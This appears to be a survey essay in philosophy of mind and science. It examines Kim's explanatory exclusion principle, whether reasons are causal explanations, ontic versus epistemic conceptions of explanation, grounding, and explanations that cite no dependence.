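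Kim's theory of events also raises a difficulty, because it defines events partly by their properties. If being a fear and being activity in nerve cells are different properties, then on this theory the man's having one and his having the other are two events, and Kim can ask which of them moved the man's arms. So Campbell can share Kim's view of what makes an explanation correct, but the scheme needs Davidson's view of events.

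### One event, one complete explanation

Even on Davidson's view, the man's behavior has two explanations, one by his reasons and one by his nerves. In the 1960s Norman Malcolm and Alvin Goldman disagreed about whether the same behavior can have both a purposive and a mechanistic explanation. Kim (1990), in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, the Spanish translation of his 1989 paper, answered that it can, subject to his principle of explanatory exclusion. This principle is that an event has at most one complete and independent explanation. By this principle, anyone who accepts two explanations needs reason to believe that one of them is incomplete or depends on the other.

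Much depends on what "complete" and "independent" mean, and according to *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, Kim acknowledged that he had no account of what a complete, independent explanation is. Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, works out the meaning from Kim's list of six ways two causes of an event can be related. A causal explanation is complete if the cause it cites was sufficient for the effect. Two explanations are independent if the causes they cite don't depend on each other in any way. Most of the examples in the table are new.

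| How the two causes are related | Example | Kim's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| They are the same event | The earthquake, and the event reported on page 5 | There is only one explanation |
| One reduces to the other or supervenes on it | A pain and a brain state | The explanations are not independent |
| Each is only part of what it took | The earthquake and the poor mortar | Neither explanation is complete |
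| One is a part of the other | The whole earthquake and its strongest shock | The explanations are not independent |
| They are links in one chain | The slipping of a fault and the shaking of the ground | The explanations are not independent |
| Each was sufficient without the other | Lightning strikes a house just as a lit match falls in the garbage | Both are complete and independent |

Only the case of the lightning and the match breaks the rule. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and Kim thought it was rare enough to allow as an exception.

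Kim bases the principle mainly on realism. If an explanation is correct because it reports a causal relation, the number of explanations should match the number of causes. Kim holds that no event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, except in cases of overdetermination. Moore quotes Kim's example of someone climbing. If what happened in the climber's nerves and muscles was sufficient for the climb, the climb would have occurred whether or not she had the beliefs and desires that made it reasonable. Kim concludes that the beliefs and desires are irrelevant to the climb.

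This works only if the climber could have had the same nerve activity without the beliefs and desires. If the beliefs and desires are identical with that activity, or if the activity makes them unavoidable, then removing them means changing the activity too, and she might not have climbed. The step from one cause to one explanation is also open to Gibb's objection that one causal relation can support several explanations.

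His other ground is simplicity. Ockham's razor is the rule that one shouldn't assume more things than necessary, and for Kim any explanation beyond a complete one is "excess baggage". Moore answers the objection that the rule is about what exists, not what people say, by pointing out that it has always applied to theories too. He mentions Copernicus, who preferred a simpler astronomy, and Laplace, who left God out of his account of the universe because he didn't need the hypothesis. But a hypothesis about God adds something that isn't in the rest of Laplace's theory. If the man's fear *is* activity in his nerves, mentioning the fear only describes the same cause again. So simplicity is a clearer reason to reject a second cause, or a second kind of property, than to reject a second explanation.

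### Replies to the principle

Many critics say that the two explanations explain different things. In Moore's example, one person describes what Susan did as an action and explains it by her reasons, while another describes the movement of her body and explains it by her muscles. Each explanandum has one complete explanation, so the explanations don't compete. Totherow's argument about Roy and the cab takes this approach, as does Campbell's scheme, in which the fear explains the attempt and the nerve cells explain the contractions.

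Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, concluded that none of the standard versions of this reply entirely succeeds. Kim's answer to the American philosopher Fred Dretske shows one problem. Dretske suggested that physical explanations account for one state of affairs and mental explanations for another. Kim replied that if physicalism is true, the second state of affairs is also physical, so it has a complete physical explanation of its own and the mental explanation is again redundant. Dretske conceded the point.

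When Kim asks for the physical explanation of the man's *attempt to keep his thoughts private*, Campbell can give an answer that Dretske couldn't: there isn't one, because activity in nerve cells doesn't explain an action described in that way. His whole reply depends on this claim. Kim might accept that no physical description shows the point of the attempt, and still insist that the physical facts determined that it would occur, since they determined everything else about the event. If he is right, the attempt has a complete physical explanation in his sense, even though nobody could tell from it what the man was trying to do.

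Another reply accepts Kim's principle but relies on its exception for explanations that depend on one another. People can often tell whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. Psychologists explain this by saying that people rotate an image in their minds, and neuroscientists can explain it by processes in the brain. Kim's principle permits both explanations as long as the mental rotation depends on the brain processes. Lee McIntyre, however, takes Kim's papers of the late 1980s to imply that where one thing supervenes on another, an event has only one genuine explanation, which is reductive. That is stricter than the principle as Kim stated it.

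Campbell uses the exception against Kim himself. Kim had argued that a lump of bronze is yellow at noon because of its microscopic structure at noon, so its having been yellow a moment earlier seems irrelevant. In the same way, if a thought supervenes on a brain state, an earlier thought seems irrelevant to its occurrence. Kim concluded that one thought can cause another only by causing the brain state on which the second supervenes.

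Campbell replies that the thought has two explanations, which cite different kinds of dependence. The thought depends causally on the earlier thought, and it supervenes on the present brain state. Kim wrote in 1994 that these kinds of dependence are "orthogonal", so it isn't clear why the explanations should compete. The two explanations also aren't independent, because the earlier thought supervened on an earlier brain state, which caused the present one. Kim's principle therefore allows both explanations.

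Kim once proposed the broader principle that if one event determines something, causally or otherwise, that thing has no other source that is separate and independent. Campbell sees no motive for the principle except to rescue the argument, and thinks it would fail to do so anyway, because the sources here are connected. This seems right as a reading of the principle. But Campbell has to assume that the earlier thought caused the later one, and Kim could reply that he doubts exactly this. Campbell also notes that his argument does not defend nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical states but are not identical with them. Most philosophers who hold that view already think that mental events have physical effects, and the argument does not address Kim's objections to that claim.

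A third group of critics denies the principle. Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane write that "any occurrence can be explained in countless ways". People can describe the same rose as red, as the color of an apple, or as either red or green, and nobody thinks these descriptions exclude one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* raises a worry that remains even if they are right. If behavior already has a complete physical explanation, people *may* also explain it by reasons, but it seems they needn't.

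### The Antipodeans

Moore builds on this worry with a stronger principle that a causal relation between two events can have at most one complete explanation, even if another explanation depends on the first. He takes the idea from a change in Kim's views about causes. Kim once thought that a pain could count as a cause of fear because it supervenes on a brain state that causes the fear. By 2005 he thought this was "an empty verbal ploy", since the brain state alone caused the fear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why we should accept dependent explanations if we reject dependent causes, and Moore answers that we shouldn't. If the physical explanation of sleep is complete, nobody strictly needs the explanation that people sleep because they are tired.

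Moore limits the principle in two ways. He says that a further explanation is unnecessary, but people may still give it. He also means only that it is *metaphysically* unnecessary, because the complete explanation already covers everything that happened. It may still be *epistemically* necessary. A small boy who asks why the baby is crying in the tub learns nothing from an account of the kinetic energy of H₂O molecules, but he understands if his mother says that the water is too hot.

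Moore uses a story by the American philosopher Richard Rorty to illustrate how people could do without psychological words. The Antipodeans are like human beings in every way, except that neurology and chemistry were the first sciences they mastered. They explain all their behavior by what happens in their nerves and never mention beliefs, desires or pains. Rorty claimed that if human beings had always talked this way, they could predict, explain and describe things just as well. Moore agrees, provided that every physical effect has a complete physical explanation. He thinks human beings need psychological words only because the neural explanation is so long and complicated.

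An Antipodean watching the man with the foil could predict every movement of his arms. From the state of his nerves, she could also predict that he would have put a saucepan on his head if there had been no foil in the house. To a human neighbor, these are obviously two ways of doing one thing. Whether the Antipodean sees this depends on what abilities Rorty gives her. If she has neural names for states that she treats as beliefs and purposes, and can tell which of them make which actions reasonable, then she has explanations by reasons in an unfamiliar vocabulary. If she has no such names, she can predict both actions very well but has no idea what they have in common. Moore could correctly reply that what they have in common isn't a further event that needs a cause, but it is still something a person can understand or fail to understand.

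Moore argues that the epistemic need is temporary, because people may rely less on psychological vocabulary as they learn more neuroscience. That may be so where a psychological word is only shorthand for a long physical explanation. It is less plausible if Campbell is right that seeing the point of an action is a separate way of understanding it, because a better account of the man's nerves wouldn't show the point of his action unless it also revealed what he believed and wanted.

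Moore would also like to show that explanations by reasons are metaphysically necessary. He thinks they could be if mental events cause behavior in their own right, through a causal relation distinct from the physical one, because the physical explanation would then leave something out. He acknowledges that this requires an answer to Kim's argument that physical causes leave no causal role for mental ones, and he doesn't offer one. His weaker result seems more secure, because even someone who thinks the physical explanation covers everything in the world can agree that it doesn't give everybody what they need from an explanation. Kim made a gain in knowledge part of explaining, so for him that need should matter to whether the physical explanation is complete.

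### Are reasons causal explanations?

Campbell went further in papers from 1998 and 2005 than in his 2017 scheme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation and Supervenience*, he held that reasons cause actions but that explaining an action by a reason is not a causal explanation. He called this view "explanatory epiphenomenalism". It differs from ordinary epiphenomenalism, the view that mental events cause nothing.

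Campbell thinks that a causal explanation brings two events under a true generalization, whereas a reason shows that the agent acted rationally. There are generalizations about reasons, such as that people who want to stay dry tend to carry umbrellas. But these describe only tendencies, and this tendency exists because carrying an umbrella is rational for such people. He also contrasts reasons with hurricanes. No strict law connects hurricanes with catastrophes, but people know roughly how wind and water destroy a town, so "The hurricane caused the catastrophe" is a good causal explanation. Campbell argues that if Davidson is right, nobody can connect a reason, described as a reason, to the underlying physical process in a similar way.

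The encyclopedia's author, Steven Yalowitz, thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. Logical explanations aren't causal because nothing in logic comes before or after anything else, whereas reasons do come before actions. Biologists explain the shape of a wing by what it is for, and this explanation is still causal, since natural selection produced the wing. The connection between hurricanes and the motions of air molecules is rough too, and if a rough connection is enough there, a rough connection between mental and physical states should be enough for reasons. Yalowitz adds that an explanation by reasons has to generalize to be satisfying. If the man with the foil often had the same fear, the same trust in foil and nothing to stop him, but never wrapped his head on any other occasion, we would begin to doubt that the fear and the trust were why he did it today.

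This criticism is persuasive. If generalizations play some part in explanations by reasons, then probability matters after all, though not in the way Double thought. Suppose Kane's businesswoman would certainly have walked on if she hadn't cared about the victim. Then her concern raised the chance of her stopping from 0 to 1/2. That makes her concern relevant in Salmon's sense and tells us something about what would have happened without it, even though it doesn't make her stopping more likely than not. Double can keep the idea that reasons must affect the probability of a choice and give up the threshold.

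An older version of the same entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanatory Epiphenomenalism*, ends with a difference between laws and reasons that does count in Campbell's favor. We can imagine pain going with a different brain state, or the laws of physics being different, and nobody has convincingly explained why particular mental properties go with particular physical ones. But it makes no sense to suppose that the man's fear and his trust in foil could equally have explained his watering the plants. Someone who grasps his reasons sees why they are reasons for this action rather than another. Yalowitz doubts that this makes explanations by reasons noncausal, but it does suggest that they provide a kind of understanding that a law, which could have been otherwise, does not.

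### The agent's point of view

In two late papers (1998 and 2010), Kim himself turned to how an action looks to the person who performs it. He describes someone who finds himself in the kitchen at night with the refrigerator door open and can't remember what he is looking for, perhaps cheese, orange juice or a bottle of beer. The person feels foolish and a little helpless, frozen in the middle of an action.

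Campbell (2013), in *Reasons and the First-Person*, argues that these papers point toward pluralism, the view that one event can have several good explanations of different kinds, although Kim denied it. Kim's account of action in these papers starts from the agent and the agent's reasons. Campbell thinks this account, if correct, might solve the problem of explanatory exclusion and let nonreductive physicalists escape Kim's arguments against them.

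The man at the refrigerator who has forgotten what he came for is a good example for a pluralist. He is already there, so he doesn't need help predicting his movements. If his wife tells him that he comes down for cheese seven nights in ten, he can guess that he came for cheese, but he still doesn't know what he wanted tonight. A complete record of his nerve activity since he got out of bed wouldn't help him either, unless someone could tell from it that he was thinking of milk. Once he remembers the milk, he understands what he is doing there and knows what to do next. A person who explains why a building collapsed gains nothing like this, because the collapse wasn't something she was doing for a purpose.

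Kim can agree with all of this and still ask whether the man's desire for milk brought him downstairs or his nerves did it alone. On Davidson's view the question is a mistake, since the desire is an event in the nerves. On Kim's theory of events it is a fair question unless being a desire for milk is the same property as being some brain state. The man's need for a reason shows how much he can gain from one explanation that he can't get from the other, but he would need it just as much on either theory of events.

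## Ontic theories: explanations as part of the world

Ontic theorists look for explanations among causes, laws and mechanisms, and treat what people learn from these as a separate matter. Suppose a man goes downstairs, opens the refrigerator and can't remember what he came for. He has no explanation of his own behavior, but in one sense, whatever brought him downstairs explains why he is there, even if he never remembers it. Ontic theorists start from this sense of "explain".

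### Salmon's three conceptions

In the late 1970s Salmon came to think that philosophers arguing about explanation often had different ideas of what they were trying to define. Drawing on papers by D. H. Mellor and Alberto Coffa, he distinguished three conceptions. On the *modal* conception, to explain an event is to show that it had to happen. On the *epistemic* conception, it is to show that the event was to be expected, or to improve someone's knowledge in some other way. This conception covers Hempel's view that explanations are arguments, James Greeno's measure of how much information a statistical theory conveys, and theories of why-questions such as van Fraassen's. On the *ontic* conception, to explain an event is to show how it fits into the patterns in the world, which are mostly causal.

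If the laws leave nothing to chance, the choice of conception hardly matters. A complete account of the shaking and the mortar shows what caused the block to fall, that it had to fall, and that anyone who had the account beforehand should have expected the fall. The conceptions give different results when chance plays a part, as when a particular radon atom decays in a particular minute. The atom didn't have to decay then, so on the modal conception nobody can explain the decay. Nobody should have expected it, so Hempel can't explain it either. On the ontic conception, a physicist can explain it by saying that the nucleus is unstable in a way that gives it a certain chance of decaying in that minute, and that it did decay.

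Mellor tried to extend the modal conception to chance events by proposing that an event with a high chance is partly necessitated, and that the higher the chance, the better the explanation. Salmon objected that measuring partial necessitation requires first assigning a probability to every statement in some language. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and he saw no good reason to prefer any one. In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, Salmon (1984) called the modal conception scientifically out of date.

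The main trouble with Hempel's version of the epistemic conception is that a statistical explanation holds only relative to what people know at the time. In *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy*, Railton points out an odd consequence. Suppose the available evidence gives an event a high probability, and better evidence then lowers it. By Hempel's rules, scientists can no longer explain the event in this way, but their old explanation was strictly correct when they gave it. It seems more natural to say that they were wrong all along. A statement about a price in colonial Havana doesn't become false when the records of it are lost. Hempel would have agreed that new evidence can't make a correct deductive explanation incorrect.

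Railton suspected that Hempel treated chance differently because he was still thinking like a determinist. A determinist believes that hidden causes settle every event, and so will see a high probability as a step toward the real, deductive explanation, and a low one as a sign that something important is missing. Someone who believes that some processes are a matter of chance has no reason to care whether the probability is high, as long as it is correct.

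Salmon's own example is a device that clicks when it detects a photon, a particle of light. It detects 99 percent of the photons that reach it and never clicks without one. When it clicks, he says, the photon caused the click and explains it. The photon would surely explain the click just as well if the device detected only 1 percent of photons. Hempel had written that an explanation fits an event into a network of laws, and Salmon changed this to a network of causes.

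Salmon admitted that causal theories of explanation had lacked a good account of causation, and he tried to supply one. He proposed that a causal process is one that can carry a mark. If somebody scratches a moving car, the scratch travels with the car. The car's shadow also moves along the road, but if a rock distorts its outline, the distortion disappears once the shadow passes the rock. On this account, explaining an event means tracing the processes that led to it and the places where they interacted.

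### Why Craver starts with the ions

Salmon was not always clear about whether an explanation is the network of causes itself or a statement that reports it. Craver, who is clearer, lists four things that people might call an explanation: Jon's lecture on the nerve signal, the mathematical model he writes on the board, the flow of ions, and Jon's own mental representation of how the signal arises. English speakers would usually call the last of these his understanding. It allows Jon to say how the signal would change if the ions were more concentrated or the channels in the membrane were arranged differently. It isn't a lecture or a text, because it has no audience.

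Craver thinks that a philosophical theory of explanation should begin with things in the world, such as ions. The theory should distinguish explaining from other things scientists do, such as describing, predicting, measuring and classifying, and it should distinguish good explanations from bad ones. He thinks nobody can draw these distinctions by studying lectures, texts or mental states alone.

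Jon's lecture about black holes in the cell shows why the form of an explanation isn't enough. It could have the same structure as a correct lecture, with equally clear diagrams and an equally vivid story, and his students could store it in their minds in the same way. The only relevant difference is that ions produce the signal and black holes don't. Likewise, a model of how a thing does work differs from a model of how it might work in that it describes the real mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations described very accurately how the membrane's resistance to the ions changes during a signal, but they warned that this success was no evidence for any particular mechanism.

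Craver accepts that some worthwhile questions about explanation, such as how to organize a lecture or draw a useful diagram, depend on the people who will use it, but he calls these questions "downstream" from the question of what explains what. He also sets aside what people accept as explanations, because they often accept things they should reject, and what they accept may vary between cultures. These facts interest psychologists and anthropologists but don't show which explanations are right. He allows that, besides causes, the things in the world that explain may include laws, symmetries, norms and reasons, and he thinks philosophers of explanation should be arguing about which of these to include.

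This is a strong argument that the correctness of Jon's lecture depends on the ions, but a much weaker argument that the ions are themselves an explanation. Similarly, the likeness of a portrait depends on the sitter's face, and a critic can't judge it from the canvas alone, but that doesn't make the sitter a portrait.

### Three claims under one name

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "ontic" for three different claims:

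- The *identity claim*: explanations are facts, causes or mechanisms in the world.
- The *reporting claim*: a correct explanation must report facts of the right kind, such as what caused the event.
- The *quality claim*: facts of this kind are all that settles how good an explanation is.

Kim accepts the reporting claim, which is close to his explanatory realism, but rejects the identity claim. In a note to his 1994 paper, he wrote that "explanation is epistemic (what else could it be?)", a remark Wright and van Eck (2018) quote against Salmon in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*. He can't accept the quality claim either, because he holds that an explanation must improve what somebody knows, and the earthquake doesn't determine whether a particular report does that. But he counts explanations by the events and relations they report, which brings him closer to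 the ontic side. If the earthquake sentence and the page 5 sentence give the same explanation because they report the same causal relation, then that relation alone seems to determine which explanation they give.

Craver accepts the identity claim for one sense of the word "explanation". He also accepts the reporting claim, since he holds that a lecture or a model conveys explanatory information only if it represents what really produces the signal. But he accepts the quality claim only within limits, because he leaves some questions about lectures and diagrams to the study of audiences. The identity claim doesn't support the quality claim. Craver himself says that explanations in the ontic sense, such as the flow of ions, are neither good nor bad, and that words like "true", "abstract" and "complete" don't apply to them.

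The philosopher Alisa Bokulich similarly distinguishes a *conception* of explanation, which concerns what explanations are, from an *account*, which concerns how they work. Someone can, as Kim does, deny that explanations are things in the world and still hold that most of them work by citing causes. Hempel denied the identity claim too, but he also rejected the reporting claim, since he required only that the statements in an explanation be true and lead to the right conclusion.

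### One causal history, many answers

Van Fraassen's examples seem awkward for an ontic theorist. If explanations depend only on the facts, it is hard to see why the right answer to "Why did the block fall?" should change with what the asker has in mind. David Lewis and Peter Railton both proposed answers to this problem.

Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of the collapse includes the earthquake, the slipping of the fault, the builders' choice of mortar, the merchant who sold them cheap sand and even the marriage of the merchant's parents. Nobody could tell all of it or would want to hear it, so a speaker chooses what information to give. She can name one cause, describe a general pattern or say what the history does not contain. In Lewis's example, an ambassador dies at a reception where a CIA agent is present. Learning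 that the agent was there by coincidence tells us something about why the ambassador died, because it rules out every causal history in which the agent's presence played a part.

Lewis used the same idea for questions with an implied "rather than". A good answer to such a question gives something in the actual history that would not have been in the history of the alternative. Asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he would say that Monash University invited him. It would not help to say that he liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, because that would have been part of the history of a visit to Wellington too.

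This gives the right results for the block. If the block next door had fallen instead, the earthquake would have been part of the history of that fall, but the poor mortar in the owner's block would not. If the owner's block had fallen on Monday, the mortar would have been part of the history, but the earthquake would not. The question determines which part of the history the speaker should mention, but not what the history contains.

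Lewis can also say what is wrong with "The event that caused the collapse caused the collapse". It tells the owner almost nothing about the causal history, beyond the fact that there was one. The page 5 sentence tells her a little more. Whether a sentence gives someone information depends partly on what she already knows, so the audience matters again, but Lewis thought that this is true of answers to questions in general. An answer about train times can be true but stale, confusing or too detailed for a particular passenger, even though the timetable itself doesn't depend on the passenger.

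Railton imagined an *ideal explanatory text*, a complete account of how an event came about, including every cause, every law and every derivation of one law from another. Nobody will ever write such a text, even for a burst pipe. An actual explanation is good to the extent that it gives people information about the ideal text. When the father asks why the porch light is on, "We're expecting company" and "The switch is closed" are different parts of the same text. Van Fraassen denied that the doctor and the town planner who explain a death on the road give parts of one complete explanation. For Railton they do, and their interests explain only why they give different parts.

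Salmon counted Railton as an ally, and Railton did think that whether an ideal explanatory text is correct depends on real mechanisms. But the text describes those mechanisms, so one can use Railton's idea without claiming that explanations are themselves parts of the world.

The quality of an explanation doesn't depend only on how much information it gives, though. Suppose the engineer gives the owner a table with the position of every grain of mortar in the building at every moment of the earthquake. This is a far larger extract from the ideal text than "The mortar was poor", and an expert with a computer might take all of it in. But it would be a worse answer to why this block fell and the next one didn't, because it hides the one difference that matters among thousands that don't. A defender of the ideal text needs to say which information matters as well as how much there is. Lewis's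 rule for "rather than" questions partly settles which information matters, and the rest depends on what the reader can use.

### Can a fact explain anything by itself?

Wright and van Eck reject the identity claim. They agree that "explanation" has several senses, but deny that one of them must therefore refer to a thing in the world. A waiter who says that the ham sandwich left without paying means the customer who ordered it. Similarly, a vet who says that some grapes explain a dog's kidney failure means that she can explain the failure by mentioning the grapes. In 1966, the philosopher Arthur Collins compared such statements to saying that a key opens a door, which it does only when somebody uses it.

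They also point out that people use "describe" in the same way. Astronomers say that an ellipse describes the motion of a planet, but nobody infers from this that there are descriptions without describers. The sentence "the ions explain the signal" is no better a reason to believe in explanations without explainers.

Their remaining argument about ordinary speech comes from David-Hillel Ruben and applies the problem with the page 5 sentence to a different target. A hurricane explains some deaths, but "The event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the deaths" seems false, even though that event is the hurricane. Wright and van Eck conclude that "explains" does not stand for a relation between events.

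Ben Sheredos, who had argued in 2016 that the two sides could be reconciled, replied in *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation* (2019) that these arguments assume what they set out to prove. An ontic theorist uses "explains" to mean something like "causes, constitutes or is otherwise responsible for". In that sense the event reported in *The Times* does explain the deaths, no matter who reported it or where. Anyone who calls the sentence false is already using the epistemic sense. Sheredos thinks that each side should let the other use the word as it likes, and that both should then see which sense helps philosophers to analyze what scientists do. *What can polysemy tell us about theories of explanation?* draws on the study of word meanings to propose that speakers transfer the meaning of "explain" from one kind of subject to another by a regular mechanism of language.

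Sheredos is right that nobody can refute a definition by pointing out that other people use the word differently. But if "the hurricane explains the deaths" means only that the hurricane was responsible for them, then ontic theorists could say everything they want to say with "cause", "constitute" and "responsible", and the identity claim becomes a decision about words. The reporting claim is still substantive, because it is a real question whether the father who wrongly blames the peanuts has explained his son's hives.

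Wright and van Eck also give an argument that doesn't depend on English usage. Scientists mostly want to explain kinds of things. A cardiologist wants to know why people get heart disease, and the state of one patient's arteries explains at most that patient's disease. But ontic theorists' examples are particular events, such as a failed valve and an oil spill, and only particular events cause anything. A class of hammer blows, for example, doesn't drive in nails. So if explanations are particular causes, they are not the explanations scientists care about most, and if they are general, they are not things in the causal world.

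Sheredos accepts that the epistemic view is better at handling general explanations but points out that particular explanations have scientific value too. An ontic theorist could also resist the argument more directly. The fact that poor mortar weakens brick walls is general, but it is as much a fact about the world as the fall of one wall. Craver includes laws among the things that explain. Only someone who thinks that explanations are always particular causes faces the dilemma.

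### Leaving out and getting wrong

Bokulich calls her own view the *eikonic* conception, from the Greek word for an image. In *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), she argues that scientists explain, in the first instance, a particular research program's representation of a phenomenon rather than the phenomenon itself. An explanation is a further representation, which leaves things out, as any picture does, and sometimes shows things that aren't there.

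One of her examples is Newton's theory of the tides. She thinks it still explains them because it is right about how they depend on the moon, even though the force it describes doesn't exist. A fiction can therefore explain, which is a serious problem for anyone who says that explanations are things in the world, because the world contains no Newtonian force that could be the explanation.

Craver answers that only representations can be false or idealized. To call a model of the nerve signal idealized is to compare it with what happens in the cell, so a critic who does this already accepts that there is something for the model to get right or wrong. Oleksowicz (2023), in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because even if an idealized model differs from the cell, a theory of explanation should say how a partly false model can still explain.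 Oleksowicz gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who reached his theory of light with the help of a model of tiny vortices that don't exist.

Oleksowicz has a point, but Bokulich's treatment of the tides suggests that a partly false account can still explain by being right about a dependence. The reporting claim can then be kept, as long as it requires explanations to be right about what depends on what and not about everything they mention. The vortices are a harder case, because a model can lead a scientist to a good explanation without being one itself.

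### Must an explanation satisfy the world or the reader?

The philosopher Phyllis Illari argued in 2013 that a good explanation of a mechanism must meet two kinds of requirement. It must describe the real causes, or it doesn't explain how the mechanism produces anything. It must also be something people can understand and use, or it doesn't give them what they want from an explanation. She thought Craver and his main opponent, William Bechtel, both accept this and disagree only about which kind to put first. She also thought philosophers should look at how scientists struggle to meet both over time, since no single moment of research shows the whole process.

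Lena Kästner and Philipp Haueis described in 2021 how each kind of requirement matters at different stages of research. Scientists usually start by characterizing a phenomenon through their own activities, such as injecting a current into a neuron and recording what happens. Their findings about the cell then limit the models they can build. When a result conflicts with the best current model, they decide what to revise partly by considering qualities such as how intelligible or general a model is.

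Wright and van Eck argue that ontic theorists give up their position when they speak of ontic "constraints" on explanation. If an explanation can meet or fail to meet a constraint, then it is a representation, and the ontic view amounts only to the platitude that representations should be accurate. Sheredos questions why only the ontic side should be seen as conceding, since an ontic theorist could equally say that epistemic theorists give up their position when they admit that causes in the world help determine whether an explanation succeeds.

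A more interesting disagreement is about whether the world supplies a single right answer. Two people can accept all the same causes and still differ over the explanation. After a building collapses, the builder's lawyer may say that the earthquake explains the collapse and the insurers' lawyer that the mortar does, though both accept that the ground shook and the mortar was poor. An ontic theorist can say that the lawyers are comparing the collapse with different alternatives, or are really arguing about blame, and that they will agree on the answer once they agree on the question. Craver and David Kaplan take this line in a 2020 paper. They define a complete explanation as one that contains all and only the factors relevant to why one thing happened *rather than another*.

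Oleksowicz thinks that by adding "rather than another" they have given up the ontic conception, because the inquirer chooses the alternative. This doesn't follow. Someone who asks how far it is to Lima has to say where she is starting from. Her plans may settle the starting point, but the distance from there to Lima doesn't depend on them.

The reply is less convincing where the inquirer's interests help to settle what counts as one mechanism. In an example Oleksowicz takes from Marie Kaiser, arteries and veins belong to the system that circulates blood and also play a part in breathing. Two physiologists who agree about everything that happens in the body may still draw the boundaries of a mechanism differently, because one wants to explain how blood reaches the muscles and the other how the body gets rid of carbon dioxide. The causes are the same in both accounts, but the body is not already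 divided into mechanisms before the physiologists decide what to explain.

Two engineers can even agree on the event and the alternative and still give different explanations. One says that the owner's block fell and the next one didn't because the mortar was poor. The other says that the mortar had too little cement for the amount of sand. Both report the same difference, the second in more detail. Whose explanation is better depends on whether the reader is a judge or a cement manufacturer, and this seems to be a good reason to reject the quality claim.

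Oleksowicz traces much of the dispute to a way of speaking that makes things in the world seem to perform acts of explaining. He thinks the debate is now really about what makes an explanation good, and that both kinds of requirement belong in the answer. Abel Peña and Cory Wright object to this change of topic in their introduction to a special issue of Philosophical Problems in Science (2023) on the debate. They argue that nobody can tell good explanations from bad ones without first knowing what explanations are. But people can often judge things well without a definition. Doctors could tell many healthy people from sick ones long before anybody had a satisfactory theory of health.

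### The color of Socrates' cloak

The same questions arise for explanations that don't involve causes. Suppose that Socrates' cloak has a color because it is green. Its being green doesn't come before its having a color or cause it. Philosophers call such explanations *metaphysical*, and many call the relation behind them *grounding*, in which a more basic fact gives rise to a less basic one without causing it.

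The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main views of how grounding and explanation are connected. *Unionists* think they are one thing, so the cloak's color having a ground is the same as its having a metaphysical explanation. *Separatists* think the explanation describes the grounding, just as the engineer's report describes the earthquake's effects. Unionists therefore accept the identity claim for grounding, while separatists accept the reporting claim and reject the identity claim.

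A related dispute is over whether there are objective facts about what metaphysically explains what. Realists say there are. A table exists because of how a great many particles are arranged, but a full description of the arrangement would be too complicated for any human to follow. If a description nobody can follow doesn't explain anything, realists must concede that what counts as an explanation depends partly on human minds. But they can reply that the description does explain the table, even though nobody could use it to explain the table to someone else.

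Antirealists think metaphysical explanation can't be separated from how people think and communicate. Naomi Thompson treats metaphysical explanations as answers to certain kinds of question. Kristie Miller and James Norton defend a theory on which the truth of such an explanation depends partly on the psychological dispositions of the person judging it, so it can be true for one person and false for another. They still require an objective connection, in which the explaining facts make the explained fact necessary.

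Thompson has also used the role of the audience against unionists. What makes an explanation successful depends partly on people, but grounding is supposed to be completely independent of them, so it is hard to see how the two could be the same. Anna-Sofia Maurin raises a different problem for separatists. Philosophers often argue that grounding runs in one direction because explanation does. But if an explanation is a report that partly depends on the minds of those who give and receive it, it is unclear why what it reports should share its features.

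Lee (2024), in *The Pragmatics of Metaphysics Explanation*, replies to both. He sets out the worry as an argument. Grounding doesn't depend on minds, but the practice of explaining does. People's preferences and interests are not a reliable guide to facts that don't depend on minds. Therefore, beliefs formed by giving and accepting explanations can't be justified beliefs about grounding.

Lee thinks the argument confuses asking a question with answering it. What people ask depends on their interests, but it doesn't follow that their interests settle which answers are right. He compares this with the word "I". If David Lewis says "I am a philosopher", the context settles that "I" refers to Lewis, and the sentence is then true no matter who is listening or what they would prefer. Similarly, the owner's interests settle whether she wants to compare her block with the one next door or Tuesday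 with Monday, but they don't affect the mortar.

This is a good reply to the general worry, as long as something objective settles which answers are relevant once the question is clear. Van Fraassen's theory, which Lee draws on for his account of questions, puts no such limit on relevance, so Lee needs the further claim that people who ask metaphysical why-questions are asking about an objective relation. Maurin's question about direction also needs a more specific answer. The flagpole example shows that explanation runs one way where causation does, but not that every feature of explanation comes from the relation behind it.

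### Explanations that report no dependence

All of this assumes that every correct explanation is backed by some relation in the world. Elanor Taylor rejected that assumption in 2018. She distinguishes a strong realism from a weaker one. On the strong version, which she finds in Kim, an explanation must identify something that makes the explanandum so. On the weaker version, which she finds in Lewis, any information about the explanandum's causes is enough. She argues that both have counterexamples.

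Some explanations work by analogy. A plumber tells a customer that the furnace "wants" the house to be at 68 degrees Fahrenheit and will keep working until it gets what it wants. A doctor compares the thyroid gland to a thermostat. Taylor argues that such analogies explain without identifying a cause, since what happens in a person who wants something is nothing like what happens in a furnace.

Other explanations appeal to rules. For example, the referee sent off the player who made a deliberately harmful tackle because the rules required him to. Taylor thinks that in many situations this is all the explanation anyone needs, and that adding how the referee came to enforce the rule would not improve it.

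Her example from statistics is more surprising. The counties of the United States with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and have few inhabitants. So are the counties with the highest rates. The explanation for both is their small populations, not anything about country life. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone in the country has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the disease in a given year. A county of 1,000 people will have no cases in about nine years out of ten, and a single case gives it ten times the national rate. A county of a million people can expect about 100 cases and will usually have between 80 and 120, so its rate will be close to the national one. The highest and lowest rates will therefore both turn up in small counties. Taylor says that this explains the pattern without describing what causes or grounds it.

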